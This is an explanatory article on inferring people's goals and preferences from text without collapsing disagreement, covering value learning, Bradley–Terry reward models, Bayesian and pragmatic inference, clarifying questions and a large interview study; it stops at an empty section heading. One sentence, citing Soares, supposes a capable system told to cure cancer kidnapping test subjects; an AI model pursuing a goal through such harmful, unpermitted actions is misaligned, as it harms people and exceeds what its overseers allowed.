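# Extracting goals and preferences from human text without collapsing disagreement into a single value

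## What does it mean to extract goals from what people write?

Extracting goals from text means working out what people want from their own words and storing the result in a form a computer program can act on. The words may come from letters to a council, interviews, free-text survey answers, public comments on a draft law or instructions to a chatbot. A clerk who reads a stack of letters and writes a memo for a committee does the same job by hand. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can do it for thousands of letters at once, and their output can feed into a decision without going through a committee.

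Most research on how machines might infer what people want has started from what they choose or demonstrate. But de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about much more than they can show through their actions. Someone who has never had the chance to vote on a street closure may still have a firm view on it and can write that view down.

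Extracting goals from text is difficult because people disagree, a single writer may want two things that cannot both happen, and many sentences can be read in more than one way. A system that returns one answer can reduce all of this to a line such as "residents want the street closed". This is a collapse, meaning that one answer has replaced several differing or uncertain wants, and readers can no longer recover who wanted what, or how much.

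### Preference, goal, value, utility

A preference is one person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) analyses it as a subjective and comparative evaluation. "I like trees" does not yet express a preference because it makes no comparison, while "I would rather have trees than parking" does. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a thin concept because an ordering of two options conveys only that one is better, without the reason.

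A goal is a state of affairs that a person wants to bring about, such as a street where children can cycle to school. A value, such as safety or independence, is a consideration that a person uses to judge options and does not hold merely as a means to something else. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) also distinguishes values from preferences and goals.

The separation matters when a new option appears. Suppose a resident prefers a closed street to an open one, and the council then proposes to let electric buses through. She may welcome them if she cares about quiet, but may not if she cares about her children's safety. Her original preference is the same in both cases, so only the value behind it helps predict her answer. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes a related argument that preferences bundle values together with other signals, so a method that takes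 every choice at face value treats an addiction as an authentic preference.

Utility is a number that represents how good an option is for a person. Economists once used the word to mean an amount of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure such pleasure, and later theorists instead built utility functions to represent a person's preferences, which they treated as basic. A utility of 6 therefore describes where an option stands in one person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note a long-standing dispute over whether it can be compared with another person's 6.

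In a hypothetical example, 100 residents write to their council about a street. The council is deciding whether to close it to all cars or to exempt people who need a car. Eighty-eight residents mildly prefer the full closure. The other 12 need the exemptions because they depend on car access.

| Residents | Utility of full closure | Utility of closure with exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a mild preference | 6 | 5 |
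| 12 who depend on car access | 0 | 10 |

The table puts all the residents' numbers on one scale, which real letters seldom justify. It also relies on somebody having read every letter correctly.

### From one person to many

Two fields are relevant to extracting goals from what people write. Value learning means inferring what people want from evidence such as their words, choices or ratings. Preference aggregation means combining several people's preferences into one ranking, score or choice. Economists and philosophers have worked on aggregation for more than two hundred years (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*). Value learning is much newer, and it began with the case of a single person.

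Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 to give an artificial agent a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on the agent's interactions so far (quoted in LessWrong's *Value learning*). In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) started from the danger of machines that pursue their goals too literally. For example, a very capable system whose only goal is to cure cancer might kidnap test subjects. As one possible remedy, he considered a system that contains a model of "the operator" and extracts the operator's preferences from it. He called human preferences "complex, multi-faceted, and often contradictory", and he listed how to resolve conflicts between different people's preferences among the philosophical problems that were hard to approach at the time.

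A year later, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the problem into a game played by a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward depends on, so the robot gains by learning and the human gains by teaching. The paper mentions groups of humans with competing objectives in one sentence, as a possible extension.

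It is reasonable to start with one person who has one utility function. The machine then lacks only knowledge of what that person wants, and more evidence can supply it. This no longer holds with many people, because more evidence may simply confirm that they want different things. Fickinger and colleagues extended the problem to many people in 2020 and noticed that each person may gain by misstating what they want when a robot serves several people.

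The term "pluralistic alignment", for building AI that treats differing values as legitimate, came a few years later. Sorensen, who coined it with colleagues, writes in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025) that the assumption of uniform values helped early research but is wrong, because values differ between people and within them. Sorensen also writes that standard training methods maximise averaged preferences, and that the people who curate most language datasets treat disagreement between raters as noise. By October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani had surveyed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related subjects in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), sorting them by whether a model should cover the range of views, follow a stated view, or represent views in proportion to how common they are.

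The older assumption persists. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 frequently cited alignment papers. By their count, 79% neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% do not say whose values they mean. The sample grew out of four papers on training from human feedback and stops in 2024, so it leans towards that method and misses the newest work. The readers agreed with each other only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value at all, and around 80% of the time on whether it names the people concerned. The 91% figure is high enough that it would still be a majority even if they had misread many of the papers.

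### Disagreement, inner conflict and doubt

Suppose a program reports that a proposal has "50% in favour". That figure could describe quite different situations. Half the residents may want the proposal and half may not, which is disagreement, a difference between people. Or one resident may see strong reasons on both sides and be torn. Or a resident may have a firm view but have written only "something must be done about the traffic here", so the program can't determine what they want done. Uncertainty refers only to this last case, where the text leaves unclear what a given person wants and the system assigns probabilities to the possibilities.

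What to do next depends on which it is. A follow-up question can clear up the vague letter, but in a divided neighbourhood it only measures the division more exactly. Its effect on the torn resident is harder to predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences. Some close in exactly one way once she has learned or reflected more. Others could close in several ways, and nothing settles beforehand which. Some never close. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether she prefers the death of two acquaintances or of one friend.

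Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to one with material security but no political freedom. Someone facing this choice may rank neither option above the other without considering them equally good. A pair of utility numbers cannot express that, because either one number is larger or the two are equal.

The evidence is often not enough to tell these situations apart. Wu and Bodhwani point out that repeated observations of the same people help to distinguish disagreement between people from change within a person, but a council with one letter per resident has no such observations. They add that a wide spread in a model's predictions may reflect real disagreement or only missing evidence.

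### Five steps from text to action

Getting from a set of letters to an action takes five steps: collecting the texts, interpreting each one, grouping similar wants, combining them, and acting. Real systems often merge some of these steps, but differences between people can be lost at any of them.

The way views are collected limits which goals can be extracted from them. If a council's form offers only "close the street" and "leave it open", 12 residents who need the street closed with exemptions will appear in the data as opponents of closure, as supporters or not at all. Better software at a later stage will not recover the option the form left out. Wu and Bodhwani describe the problem more generally, noting that respondents cannot choose a view that isn't listed, so a dataset can draw on very diverse people and still contain a narrow set of opinions.

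The preferences a study finds depend on who answers as well as on which answers are allowed. Much of the evidence used to train language models comes from annotators, people who label or compare texts. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, observe that annotators' judgments stand in for "human preferences" in general, while a project manager or client often chooses which values get priority. Only 29 of the 94 papers that Smart and colleagues read gave the number of raters. One of the more candid papers in their sample, on training the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions, acknowledged that the preferences belonged to "mostly our labelers and researchers".

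The next step is interpretation. Suppose a resident writes, "Close it if you must, but my mother's carer comes by car," and a program labels the letter "supports closure". The sentence could be conditional support or a polite objection. A better program would keep both readings, with a probability for each, and record that the carer comes by car, which is the most useful information in the letter.

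Grouping similar summaries saves people from reading a thousand of them, but it also determines who counts as agreeing with whom. If one heading, "pro-closure", covers both "no cars at all" and "no cars except for disabled drivers", the two sets of writers appear to agree about disabled drivers when they don't. Splitting groups can also distort the results. Wu and Bodhwani note that if a later step gives every group equal weight, dividing one view into two groups increases its influence, even though nobody has changed their mind.

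Combining people's data before inferring their rewards can erase their disagreements. Fickinger and colleagues describe one procedure that estimates each person's reward separately and then merges the estimates, either by adding them up or by taking the lowest to protect the worst-off person. In their experiment, they instead combine everybody's demonstrations into one dataset and infer a single reward from it. Suppose two neighbours tell the council where they would like a bench, one in full sun and the other in deep shade. Separate estimates preserve both preferences, while the combined dataset may yield a single preference for half-shade, which neither neighbour expressed. Keeping the estimates separate also lets someone switch later from adding up rewards to protecting the worst-off person, which isn't possible with only the single reward.

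Acting is the last step. The council has recorded both neighbours' wishes and understood them correctly, but it has money for only one bench. It has to choose, and it puts the bench in the sun.

### The record and the decision

The two bench stories show different kinds of collapse. The imaginary lover of half-shade is a collapse in the record, the system's stored account of what people want. The single bench in the sun is a collapse in the decision, what the system or its owner finally does. Errors in collecting, reading or grouping what people write damage the record. Combining preferences damages it only if the combined result overwrites the separate preferences.

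A toy example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues makes the distinction exact. A robot helping a person make office supplies can produce 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot starts without knowing θ, so it keeps a probability for each possible value. When it must act alone, it chooses the option with the highest average value to the person, weighted by those probabilities.

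If the robot's record puts θ at 0.5 for certain, ninety of either item is worth 45 and fifty of each is worth 50, so it makes fifty of each. If the record instead gives even odds to θ = 1, where only paperclips matter, and θ = 0, where only staples do, the average is still 0.5 and the robot makes the same choice. But with even odds, one truthful answer from the person before production starts would raise the result from 50 to 90, while under certainty the same question would gain nothing. A robot that had stored only the average could not tell whether to ask. If the two values of θ belonged to two people rather than being two guesses about one person, the arithmetic would be the same, but no question would resolve their disagreement.

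A system can preserve disagreement in its records even when it must settle on a single decision. A council can build only one street in a given place, but it can keep a list of who needed what and consult it when someone asks for compensation, when the scheme comes up for review, or when money for a second bench appears. Wu and Bodhwani accept that aggregation is useful when a system must choose an action, but they object to treating one widely acceptable answer as a description of the population.

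However, a detailed record divides people into smaller groups, which makes the estimate for each group less reliable. A system designed to find differences between groups may also report them on questions where respondents agree. Wu and Bodhwani consider preserving observed agreement as much a part of the task as preserving disagreement.

### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

In language model training, the record is often a reward model. Developers train this model on human judgments to score outputs, and then train a second model to produce outputs that score higher. Smart and colleagues describe how the data are typically collected, with a language model generating two responses to a prompt and an annotator picking the better one. In some projects, another language model picks instead.

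To get from picks to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Here u(a) and u(b) are the scores, or utilities, of the two options, and e is about 2.718. The formula raises e to the power of each score, which gives each option a positive weight. The chance that a wins is a's share of the total weight. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 2 gives about 88%, and a lead of 4 gives about 98%.

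Dividing the top and bottom by e^u(a) gives 1 / (1 + e^(u(b) − u(a))), so the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 100 to every score, for example, changes no prediction. Training starts from the annotators' picks and adjusts the scores to make those picks as probable as possible.

The Bradley–Terry formula is a special case of Boltzmann rationality, a broader model of choice that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss. In this model, the probability of a choice is proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably a person picks what is best for them. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they pick the best option almost every time. With two options of known utility and β = 1, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula.

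The model therefore allows for mistakes, but only random ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people also err in systematic ways, such as changing their answer when a question is reworded. The utility u also doesn't depend on who is choosing, so using a single score for a whole population treats differences between people as mistakes. Researchers have still extended the model well beyond choices between two options. One extension that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list covers linguistic utterances, treating what a person says as another choice that gives evidence about utility.

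## How does a system infer what a writer wants from a sentence?

If a writer's choice of sentence is evidence about utility, then so are the sentences the writer could have chosen but didn't. In a literal reading, a system ignores those alternatives and keeps every possibility that fits the words' conventional meaning. For example, "I'd like fewer cars here" could come from a resident who wants the street closed or one who wants half the present traffic. In a pragmatic reading, the system also considers why the writer chose these words over others. A resident who wanted the street closed could have written "close the street", which is shorter and clearer, so the system treats closure as less likely.

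Cognitive scientists model this reasoning mathematically in the Rational Speech Acts framework. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the framework with an example in which Alice says she ate some of the cookies. Her words would still be true if she had eaten them all, but Bob takes her to mean that some are left, because otherwise she would have said "all".

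Suppose Bob thinks it equally likely that Alice ate all of the cookies or only some of them. A literal listener who hears "some" stays at 50%. The framework assumes that Alice favours words that would lead such a listener to the truth. In its simplest setting, she picks each word in proportion to the probability the listener would then give to what really happened. If she ate them all, that probability is 100% after "all" and 50% after "some", so she says "some" one time in three. If she ate only some, "some" is her only true option, so she always says it. She is therefore three times as likely to say "some" if cookies remain. When Bob hears it, he puts the chance that cookies remain at 75%.

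Bob's conclusion depends on how he thinks Alice talks. If she says "some" to hide the fact that the tin is empty, he will wrongly conclude that something is left in it, and he will be more confident of this than a literal listener would be.

### Bayes' rule for wants

Bob's calculation is an instance of Bayes' rule, which for wants takes this form:

P(want | words) is proportional to P(words | want) × P(want)

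The last term is the prior, the probability of the want before anyone reads the letter. The term before it is the likelihood, the chance that a person with that want would write those words. Multiplying the two for each possible want, then scaling the products to add up to 1, gives the posterior, the probability of each want after reading.

Suppose a resident writes "I'd like fewer cars here", and the system initially considers it equally likely that the resident wants full closure or reduced traffic. It estimates that a person who wants full closure would write this sentence with probability 0.2, and a person who wants reduced traffic with probability 0.6.

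| Want | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full closure | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Reduced traffic | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Suppose a hundred letters contain this sentence. A program that rounds each letter to its most likely reading will report 100 people for reduced traffic and nobody for closure. If the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that readings given 75% are right 75% of the time, the expected numbers are 75 and 25. Rounding gives the best guess for each letter, but it biases the total because every error goes in the same direction. The system can estimate that roughly 25 of these people want closure without identifying which 25, but it loses that information if it stores only a label for each letter.

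If the letters are independent, the true number could differ from 75 by chance, but it would usually fall between about 66 and 84. A wrong likelihood is a more serious problem because it shifts the estimates for all hundred letters together, and adding more letters doesn't average out the error.

The prior also needs care. If the council already believes that 80% of the street wants closure, the same sentence gives only a 43% chance that the writer wants reduced traffic, so the rounded label changes to closure. Using the neighbours' views as a prior is reasonable when a letter is vague, but it leads the system to read unclear letters from the minority as support for the majority view. Rounding can then remove the minority from the record even when each reading is sensible.

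### Early experiments with feedback, advice and bookings

Researchers first estimated the likelihoods in games where they knew what each speaker was supposed to want. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), one player steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points, without seeing their values. A second player, the teacher, could see the values and sent chat messages after each round, writing whatever they liked. Teachers praised or criticised the last round in 63% of rounds, gave descriptions such as "I think Yellow is bad" in 34%, and said what the robot should have done in 6%.

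The researchers then replaced the human learner with three programs. The literal program worked out how positive a message was and which features it concerned, then adjusted its estimate of those features' values. The pragmatic program added two rules of thumb: it treated a bare mention, such as "pink circles", as praise, and it lowered its estimate for any feature the teacher had left out. The third was a small neural network trained on the earlier games between people. Playing live with 148 new participants, the literal program averaged 34.7% of the highest possible score, the network 35.0% and the pragmatic program 42.8%. The two rules of thumb therefore closed most of the gap between the literal program and human learners, who had reached 44.3% with some help from a running score that the programs didn't see.

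Drawing conclusions from what people leave out is risky outside the game. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also draw such conclusions in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*. They ask a person which of two mushrooms is better and which features mattered, treat every other feature as irrelevant, and create extra training examples by swapping the irrelevant features between the two mushrooms. This works in their setting because they asked which features mattered, so leaving one out is a kind of answer. But a resident who writes to the council about noise hasn't been asked whether she also cares about wheelchair access. She may care a great deal and assume that no council would build a street without it.

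The 2022 study by Sumers and colleagues compared two kinds of language. An instruction names an action ("take the spotted red mushroom"), while a description gives information about what is valuable ("spotted mushrooms are good"). In the model, a helpful speaker weighs the choice in front of the listener against choices the listener will later face alone:

U = (1/H) × U(present) + (1 − 1/H) × U(future)

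H is the number of choices the listener will make after hearing the advice. When H = 1, only the present choice counts, so an instruction is most useful. As H grows, descriptions become more useful because they also apply to mushrooms the speaker has never seen.

To test this, the researchers had people act as guides to mushroom-picking tourists, some of whom would visit further patches on their own. The 99 participants who passed the checks chose 2,772 pieces of advice from menus. Almost all of them switched between instructions and descriptions, favouring instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more. The researchers then measured how well different listeners would do on future patches. A literal listener scored 0.79, listeners that assumed a fixed H scored 0.83 and 0.91, and a pragmatic listener that had to infer H scored 0.94.

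To the council, "please don't close the road on Saturday" is an instruction, while "I have to get my mother to hospital appointments" is a description. The description, like the value behind a preference, still helps the council when a new option appears.

The participants also exaggerated less than the theory predicts, which favours trusting what people write. A speaker who cares only about the listener's results should sometimes exaggerate, for example by rating spots at +2 when the truth is +1, but people regularly chose the true, less effective statement. However, they had no stake in the outcome, and a resident who hopes to persuade a council has more reason to exaggerate.

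In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) gave one player a hidden set of preferences over eight flight features, such as price and airline, and asked them to tell an assistant which of three flights to book. Suppose the player says "the JetBlue flight" and that flight is also expensive. A program that looks only at the chosen flight may conclude that the player likes expensive flights. But the wording suggests that the airline mattered to the player, who could have said "the expensive one" instead.

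Their model treats an utterance as mixing two purposes, picking out a flight now and describing a lasting preference. They tested it on new sets of three flights, where a random guess would be right a third of the time. The full model chose the right flight 59.1% of the time, well above the 52.8% for a version that used only the chosen flights but only slightly above the 57.8% for one that used only the descriptions. A program that knew three of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the rest would score 60.2%. The test games were the 91 in which players had communicated best, so ordinary users' preferences would probably be harder to infer. Descriptions helped most after one or two messages, because people mention their strongest preferences first, while the chosen flights kept adding information about their other preferences.

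In all three games, the researchers assigned the speakers their preferences. This gave the researchers an answer key, which real letters lack, but it also meant that no speaker could be unsure or mistaken about what she wanted.

### Showing people the inference

More recent work returns to people with their own preferences and lets them correct the system. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) starts from a weakness of the Bradley–Terry model when options differ in many ways at once. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, but Brown also comes first in the alphabet, and nothing in a standard model makes one explanation more likely than the other.

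In one method, a language model writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films or tradition for moral dilemmas. The system then estimates a person's preferences along these dimensions and presents its guesses in words. After each choice, the person can keep or delete a guess, or move it along a scale from "skip" to "love".

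The researchers tested this with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, each making 20 choices. The named dimensions predicted choices better than the same number of random ones, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. Letting people keep or delete guesses added 4.5 points on dilemmas but made no detectable difference on films, while the finer scale added 2.3 points on dilemmas and 2.6 on films. People preferred the summaries built with their feedback in every case, and on films they clearly preferred the keep-or-delete summaries even though those predicted choices no better.

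A council could do something similar by sending each resident a line such as "you want less traffic but not a closure" and inviting corrections. That would catch many misreadings. But the film results suggest that a resident's approval wouldn't prove the line is right, because people may approve of a flattering or fluent description of themselves even if it is wrong. The summary may also have been right and the 20 film choices a poor measure of what people enjoy. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

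### Choosing a question

As with the paperclip robot, keeping probabilities lets a system work out whether to ask. Suppose the resident wants reduced traffic with probability 0.75, and that acting on the right reading is worth 1 and acting on the wrong one is worth 0. Acting now on the likelier reading is worth 0.75 on average. If a question would bring a clear and truthful answer, acting afterwards is worth 1, so the question is worth 0.25 and the system should ask if the burden on the resident is less than that. If one answer in ten is wrong, the question is worth 0.15. If one in four is wrong, it is worth nothing, because even the answer "closure" would only make the two readings equally likely, which gives the system no reason to change its choice.

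This quantity is the value of information. Many systems instead use information gain, the expected fall in entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty and equals −Σ p log p. With base-2 logarithms, probabilities of 75% and 25% give an entropy of 0.81 bits. *CLAIM* (2026) applies this approach by having several language models answer a request, grouping answers that mean the same, and picking the question that most reduces the spread across groups. But reducing uncertainty does not always help with a decision. If both of a council's plans reduce noise and danger equally, asking a resident which of the two she dislikes would not help a system choose a plan, even if it was completely unsure of her answer.

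*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that makes this calculation with language models. One step proposes several possible intentions in plain words, and another scores how well each fits the conversation. The system then simulates the answers a user might give to a candidate question and updates the probabilities of the intentions for each answer. It compares the expected result of asking, minus a penalty for asking, with the expected result of acting at once. REVOIR doesn't score intentions by the probability that a language model gives to the user's exact words, because typos and the length of a text can distort that probability. The same problem would arise in a system that reads residents' letters, and it would most affect people who write less fluently.

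On a simulated cooking task with hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk", REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, a version of REVOIR that used information gain was about as accurate but asked more questions. Standard reasoning models asked very few, and raising their reasoning effort tended to make them ask even fewer.

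Language models played the users in these tests. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), which trains a model to move from general questions to specific ones, also relies on a simulated user. That user has a complete profile and leaves a question unanswered if the profile doesn't cover it. A real resident who has never thought about electric buses may form a view while answering, and the wording of the question may shape that view. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list tests with real users as an important next step.

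REVOIR keeps its probabilities outside the language model, in a list of weighted guesses. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) tests whether a language model can update such probabilities on its own. In the paper's task, a model is shown which of three flights a user picks in each of several rounds and has to predict the next pick. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often fall back on rules such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. A model that does this gives every user the same preference, so it loses their disagreements before any preferences are aggregated.

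Training can correct much of this. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, compared two versions of a small open model, Gemma-2 9B. The first was trained to copy the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly, including its reasonable mistakes, and the second was trained on the users' true choices. The first matched the program's recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the untrained model did little better than chance. This measure favours the first version, because it was trained on the program's recommendations. Its uncertainty also followed the program's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.30, which is more telling. Training only on users' choices doesn't teach a model how unsure it should have been before it saw them.

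Even so, the trained models put more probability on their top option than the exact program did, a mild form of the rounding in the hundred letters. The evidence in this task was choices, so good results here don't show that a model can weigh an ambiguous sentence equally well.

### Behaviour does not separate wants from mistakes

Everything so far assumes that someone knows roughly how wants lead to words or actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this knowledge cannot come from behaviour alone. They describe a person using a reward function R, which contains what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes every bias and mistake. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

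A resident drives to the corner shop every day. She may enjoy driving and pursue what she wants well, hate driving and reliably do the opposite of what she wants, or want nothing in particular and drive out of habit. Each explanation pairs a set of wants with a planner, the process that turns wants into actions, and all three predict the same trips. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because one can always define a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward.

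The paper's main contribution is to show that this result, unlike most of its kind, keeps its significance even if one prefers simple explanations to complicated ones. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with each reward what p would do with its opposite. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. Describing the second pair takes only a few more symbols than the first, so preferring the simpler explanation doesn't reliably distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. Absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing, are among the simplest of all. The paper also conjectures, with supporting arguments, that any explanation people would accept as reasonable is considerably more complex.

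More data does not help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. A forum post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, explains this using Bayes' rule. When two theories make identical predictions, their relative probability stays at its prior value. Either theory will do for predicting the resident's next trip, but they imply opposite actions for a council that wants to do what she would like.

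### Do written wants escape?

A resident who drives every day can write, "I hate driving, but the bus doesn't come." This tells us that she doesn't drive because she likes it, which we couldn't learn from her trips alone.

Formally, though, writing is behaviour too. The likelihoods in the table above act as the planner, because they describe how a want turns into words. If we swap them, so that people who want closure write "I'd like fewer cars here" with probability 0.6 and people who want reduced traffic write it with probability 0.2, the same hundred letters imply that 75 people want closure, and nothing in the letters shows which pair of likelihoods is right.

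There are also ordinary reasons to doubt what people write about themselves. Some deliberately misreport what they want. A resident who would be happy with a speed limit may demand full closure as an opening bid, and the work mentioned earlier on robots serving several people found that each person can gain by doing this. Some people also misjudge themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and other work in which people saw biases in others that they missed in themselves. They conclude that one can't simply use a person's account of their own rationality, because it depends on their history and on how they are asked.

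A gap between a writer's words and actions doesn't by itself show which of them misrepresents what the writer wants. Suppose a resident writes a letter asking for fewer cars but drives 400 metres to the shop. The letter may be insincere. She may mean it and fall short, or want two things that conflict. She may also be consistent, because her own trip barely affects the traffic and she would give it up if everybody else did.

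The paper responds to its own theorem by pointing out that people infer each other's wants all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. It calls these normative assumptions and suggests finding a small set that would let a machine infer the rest from data. For written wants, two plausible assumptions are that people usually mean roughly what they write and that they know their own situation better than a stranger does. The mushroom guides who preferred true statements to useful exaggerations provide some support for the first assumption, at least where nobody has a reason to mislead.

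A second reply is to find cases where what the writer wants is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards someone knows or can label, then using it to learn how behaviour relates to rewards. A council could do a modest version by interviewing 20 of the 100 writers at length. If nine of them want closure, the estimate of 25 in 100 is probably too low, and the council can correct its reading of the other 80 letters. This assumes that the interviews are more trustworthy than the letters, which is a much weaker assumption than trusting the letters outright.

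A third reply, from economists, is to change the situation and see what people do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why observing one situation isn't enough. A reward equal to the logarithm of how often a person takes each action fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but it can give wrong predictions once the environment changes, as it does when a council redesigns a street. A trial closure would therefore be informative. Such experiments can separate many rival explanations if people pursue their wants competently, but not the ones Armstrong and Mindermann describe, where the person's competence is unknown. The 2026 paper also reports a more hopeful result from 2021, that some predictions about new situations hold even when the preferences behind them remain partly undetermined.

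So the theorem still applies to written wants, but its worst cases are less troubling in practice. No amount of data can refute the theory that every resident writes the opposite of what she wants, but a council need not take it seriously. The more realistic errors are smaller ones, such as slightly wrong likelihoods, bargaining, and answers that depend on the question, and follow-up interviews can reduce some of them. A system should therefore store the original sentence and the likelihoods it used along with the inferred want. If the interviews show that a likelihood of 0.2 should have been 0.4, someone can then reinterpret all hundred letters, and the expected number for closure rises from 25 to 40.

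## What if one person wants things that conflict?

Better likelihoods would improve the council's count of who wants closure and who wants less traffic, but the count would still put each writer in only one column. A resident may want both a quiet street and delivery vans that can reach her door, and no single column would be correct for her, even if someone read her letter perfectly.

Mixed wants like these appear throughout *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages.

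### How the interviews worked

Claude worked from a set list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to each person's answers. In *what the ai*, a transcript one participant posted online, Claude first asks what the person last used a chatbot for, then what they would choose if they could wave a magic wand and AI could help with anything in their life. The list also covered whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and whether it could develop in ways that went against the vision or the person's values.

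Anthropic also used Claude to categorize the answers by what each person wanted, whether they were getting it, what they feared and how they felt about AI overall.

The interviewees were active Claude users who had found AI useful enough to keep using it. About 38,000 of them, nearly half, lived in North America or Western Europe, and about 2,000 lived in sub-Saharan Africa. The percentages describe Claude users who accepted an invitation and may not hold for anyone else.

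What people report in such interviews can also differ from what they do. In an earlier pilot with 1,250 professionals, Anthropic (2025) found that 65% described AI's main role in their work as collaboration and 35% as doing tasks for them. In actual Claude conversations, the split was 47% collaboration and 49% doing tasks. Anthropic lists people misdescribing their own habits as one possible explanation, but the two samples contained different people, so the difference doesn't prove it.

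### One label for hopes, several for fears

Claude gave each person's hope a single primary category. The largest was "professional excellence", at 18.8%, followed by personal transformation at 13.7% and life management at 13.5%. "Time freedom", which covers time for family, friends and rest, came to 11.1%. Because each person counts once, the nine categories and the 1% who expressed no vision add up to about 100%. Claude could give one interview several concern labels, because people tended to name more than one worry. People averaged 2.3 concerns each, and the thirteen most common concerns add up to about 194%.

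If everybody in a population cares 55% about work and 45% about family time, a table with one label per person would show 100% for work and nothing for family. If everyone then shifted slightly, to 45% and 55%, the table would flip to 100% for family. Allowing several labels per person would give 100% for both. The table would then show that everyone cares about both, but not how much, since people who each cared 95% about work and 5% about family could produce the same table. A system that needs to know how much each person cares about each goal has to estimate and store those weights for each person.

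When one person wants things that conflict, rounding their answer to a single value hides a conflict that the interviewer may have understood perfectly well, whereas in the hundred letters about traffic it hid doubt about what each writer meant.

The interviews give some idea of how much a single label leaves out. Other classifiers recorded the benefits that people discussed substantively at any point in the conversation. Half of the interviewees discussed saving time, though only 11% had time freedom as their primary hope. A third discussed learning, while 8% had it as their primary hope. The categories don't match exactly, since someone may save time at work to win a promotion rather than to get home for dinner, and discussing a benefit doesn't mean wanting it most. Still, 11% is probably far too low an estimate of the share of people who care about having more time.

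Giving each person a single label shows what people want most, and it stops a talkative interviewee from counting three times as much as a terse one. But the results become misleading when a reader or another program treats a table of first choices as a table of everything people want.

### What the follow-up question changed

Many interviewees first talked about productivity. When Claude asked what achieving their vision would make possible, other priorities came up. People who had wanted to automate their email turned out to want more time with their families. One office worker in Colombia said that working more efficiently had given them time to cook with their mother the previous Tuesday.

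Anthropic treats the later answer as the real one, which is often reasonable because automating e-mail is usually a means to something else. But the question also influences the answer. Someone who has just been talking about better work can hardly reply "better work" when asked "what would that enable?" *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction constructs preferences as well as revealing them. If so, the interviewer may have helped produce some of the wishes for family time.

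A comparison with a random group that got a different follow-up would show how large this effect is. Without that comparison, keeping both answers and the question asked between them is safer. The person asked for help with e-mail, and a system that stored only "family" would lose that request.

### Hopes and fears in the same person

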